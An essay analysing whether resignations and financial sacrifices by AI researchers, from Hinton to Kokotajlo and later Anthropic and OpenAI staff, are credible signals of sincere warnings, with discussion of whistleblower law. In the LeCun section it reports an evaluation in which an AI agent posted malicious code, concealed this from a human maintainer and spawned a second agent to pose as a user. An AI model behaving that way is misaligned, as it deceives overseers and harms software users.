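The Oppenheimer case supports the advocates on one point, that employers fear the reaction to a formal removal. Strauss and Nichols wanted a quiet resignation because they expected a removal to anger scientists, and congressional staff had already worried about making Oppenheimer a martyr. But once he made them act, they wrote the charges, chose the judges and decided what to publish, and people still disagree about the real reason for his removal. Garrison had even proposed that the AEC restore the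 clearance and simply not consult Oppenheimer until his contract ran out in June. Strauss refused, but a company with a troublesome researcher would probably welcome such an arrangement. A resignation with a stated reason seems more likely to convince outsiders, though refusing to resign may well have more effect on colleagues who watch it happen.

Not everyone in these arguments thinks staff should make costly gestures. A commenter in *safety researchers should take public stance*, another LessWrong discussion, said that when a researcher makes no such gesture, people should consider whether he simply disagrees before they conclude that he is corrupt. Someone who favours gradual improvements could do harm by using up his influence inside a lab on a protest.

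A researcher who has promised himself to refuse harmful work may also never receive an order that he recognises as harmful. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that labs seldom need to force safety researchers to build more capable systems, because most of the safety work they assign already helps to justify building them.

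## Authority with little sacrifice: Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google

Oppenheimer lost far more than he had agreed to risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google by choice in May 2023 and seems to have lost very little, yet his warning became one of the best known in the field. Hinton had spent decades developing neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, and most of today's AI is built on them. This work, rather than the size of his sacrifice, gave people good reason to take his warning seriously.

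### His reasons for leaving

Hinton told The New York Times, in an article published on 1 May 2023, that he had quit Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that part of him now regretted his life's work. In a tweet the same day, quoted by WHDH, he denied that he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly.

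Hinton mentioned his age from the start. "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," he said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he left mainly because he wanted to retire. He was finding it harder to program and making more mistakes. Only the exact timing had to do with AI, he said, because he wanted to talk freely at an MIT conference. MIT Sloan reports that he told the conference, two days after the article appeared, "I'm sounding the alarm".

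Google urged Hinton to stay and work on AI safety, and he thinks he could have spoken about the subject while he was there. But he said that people who work for a big company censor themselves, and that it would have felt wrong to damage Google while working for it. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, notes that in March, while still at Google, Hinton had already told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less and that people had to think hard about how to control it.

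Both accounts can be true, since a man who is ready to retire can time his departure to suit a speech. But his departure is weaker evidence of sincerity if he was ready to retire anyway. If 60% of sincere scientists in Hinton's position would have retired that year, and 50% of insincere ones, his departure would raise the probability that he was sincere from 50% to only 55%. The 2025 account is also more believable because it flatters him less. He could have kept the story that he left on principle, which journalists were still telling in September 2026, when Lichtenberg wrote that he had left "specifically so he could speak freely about risk".

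### What he gave up and what he kept

Hinton had joined Google for the money. He has a son with learning difficulties, and he wanted several million dollars to be sure his son would never end up on the street. He couldn't earn that as an academic. In 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, a neural network that was unusually good at recognising objects in photographs. They formed a company around their work, and Google bought it at auction for $44 million. When the podcast's host asked in 2025 what he would tell his children to do about AI taking people's jobs, he said he had worked for Google for ten years and "they have enough money".

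| | Gave up | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay for a part-time job | His share of the $44 million and ten years of earnings |
| Position | Vice president and engineering fellow | His standing at the University of Toronto |
| Information | A view of Google's unreleased systems | Contacts throughout the field |
| Goodwill | Apparently none | Friendly relations with Google |

*Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* gives Hinton's job title, but neither his salary nor the value of any shares he forfeited seems to be public. Even a large salary would have mattered less to him than to a younger researcher, because he had already earned the money he came for. Losing access to inside information may have been more serious. He had seen Google's chatbots about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they helped change his mind about the danger.

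Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked Hinton for a decade of contributions. The company later gave C$10 million for a professorship in his name, according to Google's *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto*. By contrast, his cousin Joan Hinton, a physicist at Los Alamos, was so angry about the atomic bombings that she moved to China, he told the podcast.

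By the three conditions for a costly signal, Hinton's departure is weak evidence of sincerity. He gave up little that he wouldn't soon have lost by retiring. Everybody could see that he had left and why, but outsiders couldn't see how much money was involved. He also gained an audience, which an insincere person would have enjoyed just as much. Within days, Royle (2023) reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* that Musk and the White House had sought his advice. Critics who dismiss the episode as a retirement are therefore roughly right about the sacrifice, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

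Meredith Whittaker had taken a larger risk at Google than Hinton did. She organised employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and after their protest letter attracted attention she realised that the company would eventually push her out. She left in 2019, and Google said it was her choice. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the harms of AI. Sara Brown reported that Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker complained that people like Gebru had taken "real risks" much earlier in their careers and that Hinton had not supported them.

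Whittaker is right that she and Gebru risked more than Hinton did. She suspected that people took him more seriously because they were "hearing it from the father", and objected that his authority counted for more than their sacrifice. But she and Gebru were warning about military contracts and harm to marginalised people, while Hinton was warning that AI might escape human control. Their greater sacrifice is evidence that they believed their own warnings, not that his was wrong, although Whittaker also thought his fear was a distraction.

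### Expertise and sacrifice

While a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, expertise helps a listener judge whether a sincere speaker is likely to be right.

Suppose a listener initially thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real. An honest expert would warn of it in 80% of cases where it is real and 20% of cases where it isn't. For an honest amateur, the figures are 55% and 45%. Insincere speakers always warn, because they want attention.

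| Speaker | Chance that the speaker is insincere | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 60% |
| Expert | 10% | 75% |
| Expert | 0% | 80% |
| Amateur | 0% | 55% |

A sacrifice can reduce doubts about sincerity, but it can't improve an amateur's judgement. An amateur who gave up everything would still move this listener only to 55%. An expert whom people already mostly trust would move the listener to 75% without giving up anything, and a dramatic sacrifice could add at most another five points. Hinton was probably in this expert's position in 2023, since few listeners had much reason to think he was lying.

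How much weight his expertise deserves is less clear. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Toronto who also works on Anthropic's alignment team, argues in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) that Hinton's long record of connecting AI with human cognition makes his judgement of AI's abilities and motivations more credible. That seems fair about abilities. But knowing how networks learn is different from knowing how to forecast what societies will do with them, and Hinton told the BBC he was an expert on the science, not policy. He often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, and he said in 2025 that this was "just gut". He also admitted that he had recognised the risk only in the last few years, 20 years after others had. The 80% in the example may be too high for him.

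### Whether any of this was a cost

Hinton would have had his reputation as a founder of the field whether or not he was sincere, so having it did not make his warning a costly signal. But heput that reputation at risk by warning of a catastrophe, because a famous scientist looks more foolish than an unknown one if such a prediction fails. This risk is something like the tied-hands costs in Fearon's model. It was modest, since a 10 to 20% chance with no date is very hard to refute.

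He also had to admit that he had been wrong. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views. He gave reasons for the change that other researchers could examine. In his last years at Google, he was trying to run language models on analog hardware to use much less energy, and this work led him to notice an advantage of digital systems. Identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then average their connection strengths, so each copy gets what the others have learned. People have to share knowledge slowly, in sentences. He was also struck that Google's PaLM language model could explain why a joke was funny.

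Hinton's admission that he had underestimated neural networks is useful evidence mainly because he changed his mind after seeing what the new systems could do. Someone who had predicted disaster for 20 years would have warned in 2023 regardless. The admission probably hurt his pride little, since he had spent 50 years promoting neural networks and may not much mind announcing that they work better than he expected.

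Hinton didn't quite disown his life's work, which would seem a much heavier sacrifice. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He had stopped answering questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, who said that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet". Six months later, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reported that he had no regrets. When a journalist asked about them, he had sent a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". He explained that nobody thought the technology would succeed when he began. An observer who treated his regret as a blow to his own legacy was relying mostly on headlines. Whittaker also pointed out that penitence brings a "glow".

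Having no employer to protect isn't a cost to Hinton, but it makes what he says more credible, as Crawford and Sobel's work on cheap talk would suggest. Hinton saw that this applied to praise as well as criticism, and told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, which would be "more credible if I don't work for Google". In 2025 he said he had an advantage over colleagues still in the industry: "I'm older, so I'm unemployed". He hasn't cut every tie with the industry, though. Hogg (2024) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google a year ago* that he was backing CuspAI, a start-up that wanted to use AI for carbon capture. That connection gives him little reason to exaggerate the danger.

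Hinton's largest sacrifice may be the retirement he said he wanted. He told the podcast that he had "done a very bad job" of retiring and that his main mission was now to warn people. Years of interviews and conferences in his late seventies are an instalment cost in Quek's sense, and nobody could have observed it in May 2023. He does seem to enjoy some of the work, since Rothman found him a raconteur who likes talking about himself.

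### His warnings since 2023

Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 for his work on neural networks. He criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the press briefing, according to Fortune (2024). The prize gave him a larger audience but no one a new reason to believe his forecasts, because it rewarded discoveries he had made decades before he became worried about AI.

Hinton's estimates have not moved steadily towards alarm. In June 2025 he guessed that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at almost everything, was 10 to 20 years away, but said it might take 50. In January 2026 he told the University of Toronto that AI would probably overtake people within the next few decades. The university was announcing a $700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support his advocacy, funding he could hardly have planned on when he left Google in 2023. In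 June 2026 he applied the argument about incentives to the people building AI, saying that if he had stock options and wanted a trillion dollars quickly, he would "just build a huge computer" (Fortune, 2026).

Hinton sounded more worried in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series he co-founded. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The most alarming forecast that week came from the other speaker, former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

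### Yann LeCun's disagreement

Yann LeCun worked under Hinton as a young researcher and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with him and Yoshua Bengio. In 2023, while running AI research at Meta, LeCun told Rothman, "I'm not scared of A.I." He thought it would be relatively easy to design systems whose objectives matched people's, and that the desire to dominate had nothing to do with intelligence and came from testosterone.

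Hinton told Rothman that an effective system needs to set its own subgoals, and that getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. A machine with no hormones and no desire to dominate might therefore seek control just to finish its task. LeCun's remark about testosterone doesn't rebut this argument, but his claim about design would if it were true, because a system that reliably had the right objectives would not take control that people didn't want it to have.

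Their disagreement is partly about engineering, and there is now some evidence on it. In Toronto, Christiano described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. This behaviour is much closer to what Hinton predicted than to LeCun's picture of systems that are easy to align. But an agent that deceives one maintainer is far from one that could take over, so the test doesn't establish the odds Hinton gives.

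Hinton held a view similarly relaxed to LeCun's for most of his time at Google, and there is no sign that he was insincere. This weakens the case for discounting LeCun's opinion because he was working for Meta, even though Hinton's gains credibility from his independence. LeCun could not have proved his sincerity by resigning either, because someone who thinks AI is safe has no reason to leave a company for building it, so costly departures can provide evidence only about people who are worried.

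Bengio is worried too, but a two-to-one majority among the three prizewinners doesn't settle the question, because all three have worked on the same ideas for decades and their opinions are hardly independent. Hinton and Bengio also disagreed about what to do. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, and Hinton did not. Hinton told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise companies publicly before he quit. But even after leaving, he told the BBC that development shouldn't stop, because he expected more benefits than risks in the short term and thought China would gain a big lead if the United States stopped.

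## Giving up money to speak: resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic

Hinton had already earned the money he joined Google for, and Google doesn't seem to have penalised him for speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI a year later, most of his family's wealth was in OpenAI equity, and the company threatened to cancel it unless he promised never to criticise OpenAI. He refused. His refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity than his resignation, because people resign for many reasons, but hardly anyone would turn down that much money except to keep the right to speak.

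### How OpenAI's exit terms worked

OpenAI often paid employees more in equity than in salary. The equity came as profit participation units, which vested on a schedule and entitled the holder to a share of future profits. Because OpenAI was a private company, holders could not sell units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised.

The paperwork employees signed on joining OpenAI required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their vested units. Unvested units went back to OpenAI in any case, which is normal. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past grievances, so even a new employee who read the clause carefully might have seen nothing alarming in it.

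The document he received on leaving went much further. It forbade him to criticise OpenAI for the rest of his life or to reveal that the agreement existed. In at least two cases, the company gave people seven days to sign instead of sixty. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

People who signed could also lose their units if they later broke the promise. When one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. He might then never be able to sell his units, though OpenAI could truthfully say it hadn't taken them away.

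Under these terms, a departing employee who wants to remain free to criticize OpenAI risks losing equity. If he has vested units worth V and sees a probability p that OpenAI will cancel them or block their sale, refusing to sign has an expected cost of p × V. With $2 million in units and an even chance of losing them, that is $1 million. An employee who has nothing bad to say can sign without giving up anything he values, but a would-be critic must accept that expected cost or keep quiet. This is close to the difference in costs that Spence's model requires. Refusing to sign also can't be explained by exhaustion or a better job, as a resignation can.

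Giving up money to speak doesn't show what kind of critic a person is. Someone who hated his manager might refuse to sign a non-disparagement agreement for much the same reason as someone who feared human extinction.

Because signers could not mention the agreement, others could not see the financial cost of speaking out. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was satisfied or had signed. Former employees couldn't tell current staff about the terms, so many staff first saw the full document in their last days at the company, when they had the least time to think about it.

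### The company's reversal

Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) made the terms public on 17 May. OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources thought this was a new policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

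Sam Altman posted the next day that the provision should never have been in any OpenAI document, and that he hadn't known about it. Leaked papers made his ignorance harder to believe, because his signature was on the April 2023 documents that let OpenAI cancel the units of anyone it dismissed and decide who could join a tender offer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but he had signed a letter demanding a release within sixty days. OpenAI was still issuing such paperwork on 29 April. Executives sometimes sign things they haven't read, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew what the terms were for.

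On 23 May OpenAI wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from the promise not to criticise it. Quartz quoted the exception, for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

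Few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compared statements by former employees to the "warrant canaries" that some internet companies use. Such a company states on its website that it has never received a secret demand for customer data, and removes the sentence if one arrives. Former employees could similarly state that they had no secret agreement. This takes a minute to write, but it is informative because anyone who had such an agreement would have to lie, and their former employer would know it.

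OpenAI also kept its control over equity sales. It said it expected former employees to go on selling at the same price wherever they worked, but it stopped short of promising that critics could sell. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiled a former researcher with $700,000 of OpenAI equity that he considers overvalued and can't sell. Nothing suggests that the company is punishing him. But anyone who needs a former employer's permission to cash out most of their savings has a good reason to avoid criticizing it.

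Anthropic faced a milder accusation in 2024. A critic citing private information alleged that it had offered at least one employee a large sum for a secret promise never to criticise it, although he knew of no threat to vested equity. Employees may find a reward for silence less offensive than a penalty for speaking, but someone who turns down $1 million to stay free to talk gives up as much as someone who loses $1 million for talking.

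### What Kokotajlo expected to lose

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on how companies and governments should manage AI. He quit in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most tasks). He estimated that his OpenAI equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts its value at nearly $2 million. If both figures are right, his family had at most about $350,000 without it.

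He appears to have kept the units. The memo of 23 May covered people who hadn't signed, and Sayidali and colleagues write that the company "backed down". He said in 2025 that things had turned out better than he expected. It is not publicly known whether he has sold any units.

Kokotajlo's refusal still has value as a signal even though he kept the money, because that value depends on the loss he expected when he decided. He lost far less than he expected, while Oppenheimer lost far more than he expected when he dissented. If Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was 90% likely to take his $2 million, he accepted an expected loss of $1.8 million, and the company's later decision to let him keep the money doesn't reduce that figure. If he thought OpenAI was bluffing and put the chance at 5%, his expected loss was $100,000.

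The evidence favours the higher figure. Before Piper's story appeared, Kokotajlo had written about the equity as something he had given up. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had expected one small news story and some sympathy from people who worry about AI safety. He didn't know whether such agreements were standard practice, and he was afraid of breaking the law. Patel suggested that the threat was an obvious bluff in retrospect, because OpenAI could never have defended it in public. Kokotajlo wasn't confident of that at the time. The same refusal in June 2024 would have been much weaker evidence of sincerity, because the person refusing would have already seen the company retreat within a week.

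Kokotajlo told Patel that his forecasts made the decision easier. He thought a superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he asked himself whether extra money was what he would want afterward. In Spence's model, the sacrifice has to be easier for believers than for pretenders in this way. Kokotajlo also said that his family had plenty of money after his two years at OpenAI, and that losing the units would have made basically no difference to their well-being. That makes the sacrifice smaller than the 85% figure suggests, though he was looking back from a comfortable position.

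It is less clear what belief the refusal supports. When he gave up the equity, Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. He was protecting his independence more than any particular warning. The warnings came later, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him as saying that June that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. He was free to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still covered them.

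The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* forecast, told Patel that the attempted sacrifice was an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence". He is right about honesty, but the predictions about AI that Kokotajlo published in 2021, many of which came true, are better evidence of competence.

Before Kokotajlo, most people leaving OpenAI signed the document, but their signing is weak evidence that they were content. He knew several friends who signed on their last day without reading all of it. Others may have accepted an argument he also found powerful, that they could sign now and criticise OpenAI later because it would never dare to sue. Someone who reasoned that way might have been just as frightened as Kokotajlo and better at judging whether OpenAI would sue.

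Leopold Aschenbrenner may have made a larger real sacrifice. Kokotajlo understood that Aschenbrenner had no vested equity when OpenAI dismissed him, because he had worked there for less than a year, and that the company offered to let his units vest if he signed. He apparently refused and got nothing. Neither Kokotajlo nor Patel was certain of this account. If it is right, Aschenbrenner suffered both an imposed loss, when OpenAI dismissed him, and a voluntary one, when he turned down the equity.

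### Leike, Sutskever and Saunders

Three of Kokotajlo's colleagues who resigned that spring or a little earlier had worked on superalignment, OpenAI's project for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the project with Jan Leike, and William Saunders was a researcher on the team.

| Name | Gave up | Said on leaving | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
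| Daniel Kokotajlo | Equity he put at 85% of his family's wealth, as he then believed | He had lost confidence in OpenAI | A nonprofit forecasting group, the AI Futures Project |
| Jan Leike | An executive post and leadership of the team | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | The post of chief scientist | He was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI | His own company, Safe Superintelligence |
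| William Saunders | His research job | Nothing about his reasons | Public criticism of OpenAI |

Leike first posted only "I resigned". A few days later, on 17 May, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but a person on the team said the company often refused requests for a fraction of that. The complaint was fairly specific, and OpenAI had the records to rebut it if it was false.

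Leike also took some risk. He posted hours before Piper's story and six days before OpenAI released people from their agreements, so his vested units were in danger unless he had a private arrangement. But he soon moved to Anthropic and continued similar research. As a competitor's employee, he benefits when people distrust OpenAI, and he kept his career and presumably a high salary. His departure is good evidence that he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, but much weaker evidence that he thought nobody should be building such systems, because he joined another company that builds them.

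Sutskever's praise is hard to interpret. He had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, then publicly regretted it. If he had signed the standard agreement, it would have barred him from criticising OpenAI but not required him to praise it, so his praise is slightly more informative than silence. He then founded a rival company with "safe" in its name, perhaps because he doubted OpenAI or perhaps because he wanted to run something himself. His shares in the new company could also be worth more than anything he gave up.

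Saunders is the best example of how the agreements hid people's opinions, because his silence could easily have been mistaken for contentment. He resigned in February 2024, gave no reason when he posted about it online, and answered "no comment" when someone asked for one. By August he was criticising OpenAI openly. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports that Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith".

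Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left by that August. He described those who left as "individually giving up" and suspected that they shared his fears, but admitted he couldn't speak for all of them. His list of departures included John Schulman, another co-founder, and several people who said little in public. A team that loses nearly half its members in a few months certainly has a problem, but we can't tell from the count alone whether it was danger, computing power, Altman, or better offers from competitors.

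### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. That plan removes two motives an observer might otherwise suspect, building a reputation among AI companies and earning speaking fees. But he said so little about Anthropic that it's hard to tell which belief his departure is evidence for.

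Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week over a much narrower issue. The company had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an article for The New York Times, she argued that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to break its own rules about how it used their trust. Readers can check her prediction by watching what OpenAI does with advertising, so they need to rely less on her sincerity than on Sharma's.

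Neither Sharma nor Hitzig seems to have published how much equity they gave up, so an outsider can't tell how costly either signal was. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also left that same week. Their farewells were friendly, but Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew counted all four as examples of "loud quitting", which shows how easily several departures can look like one protest even when the people leaving have little in common.

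Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) dates his resignation post to that Tuesday, although other reports give the day before or the day after. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces it in full. Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He claimed that executives and senior researchers sounded sensible in the press, but wrote that "I hear the same people express fear privately". He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

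He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down together, but thought that preventing a global race might require a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities". His post contains opinions and accounts of private conversations but no documents, which affects how well readers can judge whether he is right more than whether he is sincere.

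Most of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 worked on safety and were probably worried before they started. Coxon, by contrast, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous amount of data and acquires most of its abilities. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on interviews in New York Magazine, reports that the work at first seemed to him much like any other mathematical research, and that he left the large questions to other people. Then he looked at what Anthropic expected its next models to do and realised that he might be afraid of them. A warning from someone who joined without much fear and became afraid on the job is more informative than one from someone who was already afraid.

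Coxon resigned in September and gave up equity that would have started to vest in November. Nobody has published its value, but with Anthropic about to go public, an opportunist would surely have waited until November and then posted the same text. If Coxon was sincere, he had a reason not to wait, because he would have spent those two months helping to build what he feared.

His OpenAI equity might give him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives while he still owned part of it. If OpenAI still controls when he can sell his shares, he was criticising a company that could decide when he gets his money. The risk was probably small, because OpenAI has said that it won't cancel vested equity, but taking it is some evidence that he was sincere.

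Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. Someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to volunteer that he had seen no such compromise.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit within a month of Coxon. He argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). By then a departing researcher could expect a large audience, which Coxon could not have counted on. Researchers who stayed were organising too, in what *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described as a rebellion by elite staff. In terms of the earlier model, the reward for a public resignation had gone up and its social cost had probably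 gone down. Robinson may have been as sincere as Coxon, but resigning publicly in October was somewhat weaker evidence of sincerity.

New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. According to 不懂经, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to working with the military, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. A resignation over a military contract is evidence that the person objects to military work, but it doesn't support a warning about extinction that the person gives in the same interview.

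不懂经 also points out that these people had known about the dangers all along, and that some had joined because of them, but that they lost trust in the companies and their leaders. If that is typical, outsiders who read a wave of resignations as news about the technology are partly misreading it. One of the eight doesn't sound like someone who had calculated what a resignation would signal. This person's plan was to refuse to take part, resign, probably tell everyone, and then have no idea what to do.

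### Whistleblower protection and the strength of the signal

Kokotajlo's refusal convinced people because it was expensive. Whistleblower laws try to reduce what people lose by speaking out. If they work, speaking out becomes weaker evidence of sincerity, and a listener might wonder whether such laws are a good idea.

Suppose a company has 200 insiders, half of whom sincerely fear what it is doing. Without protection for people who speak out, 10 of the sincere people and 1 of the others speak, so 91% of the 11 speakers are sincere. With protection, 40 sincere people speak and so do 20 others, some of whom want attention or revenge on a manager. Only 67% of the 60 speakers are then sincere.

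The public is probably still better off with the 60 speakers, because some of them will bring documents, and a document's value as evidence doesn't depend on the speaker's motives. A test result showing that a model escaped its safeguards is just as alarming if the employee who reported it wanted revenge. If one speaker in five has something an investigator can check, protection raises the number of such disclosures from about 2 to 12.

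Silence also becomes more informative when a lab drops exit terms like OpenAI's. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, and 60 of them are worried. If the terms let only one worried person speak, 59 of the 99 who stay silent are worried, almost the same proportion as before. If the lab drops the terms and 40 of the worried people speak, only 20 of the 60 who stay silent are worried. An outsider can then reasonably guess that a former employee who says nothing was fairly content.

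Protection covers losses that an employer inflicts, such as dismissal, so a person who wants to prove his sincerity can still give up unvested shares, as Coxon did.

Existing law gave Kokotajlo little protection. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report lawbreaking, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, and the risks that worried him were not illegal. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

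But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed the special protections to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Kokotajlo might have qualified, but Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, probably would not have. The law also does not protect a post on X, because the employee must report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to act.

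The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors in any role, cover warnings about dangers that break no law, and stop companies from using contracts to make people waive their rights. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called on lawmakers to strengthen the proposals before them. There was little sign of progress on AI safety in general in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to speed through two other safety measures, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

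The federal bill also protects reports to officials, Congress and supervisors, but not announcements to the public. Protection and credibility therefore conflict less than it first appears. An official who receives a private report can demand records and question other staff, so the informant's sincerity matters less. People who read a resignation post can do neither, but under these laws its author still gives up about as much as before to speak publicly.

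Even a good law can't fully protect employees who speak out, because they have to show why the company punished them. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026, after she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child exploitation. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

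Kokotajlo asked for something simpler than protection from retaliation: making it legal to go to the government with a fear about AI. He told Patel that this alone would change some people's decisions, because he had been so afraid of accidentally breaking the law himself. Spence's model suggests that he was right to single this out. A good signal has to be harder for insincere people to send, but fear of breaking the law probably weighs most on conscientious people. Removing that fear could lead more people to speak and raise the share who are sincere.

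## Does sacrifice make people believe a warning?

Bayes' rule shows how much more a careful observer should trust Kokotajlo after he turned down nearly $2 million. Real audiences may react more or less strongly than that, or for other reasons. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how listeners treat speakers who have something to lose, and most of their experiments suggest that listeners trust such speakers more. Sacrifice does much less to explain the huge audience Coxon reached in September 2026.

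### Arguing against one's own interest

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the classic experiment, *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, in 1966. They gave students a newspaper interview about how much power the courts should have. The speaker was either a respected public official or a habitual criminal. When the criminal asked for more lenient courts, opinion moved slightly the other way. When he asked for tougher courts, which could only hurt him, he was about as persuasive as the official.

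Napolitano gained so much because he started with so little credibility. The official could argue for tougher courts without needing a similar gain in credibility. Hinton's position in 2023 was similar to the official's.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. A speaker with a knowledge bias believes what he says, but his background has given him a one-sided view of the facts. A speaker with a reporting bias says what suits him or his audience, whatever he believes. The researchers gave students at the University of Massachusetts a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded students more when they thought the speaker had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than when they thought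 he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. Students also judged speakers less sincere for telling an audience what it wanted to hear.

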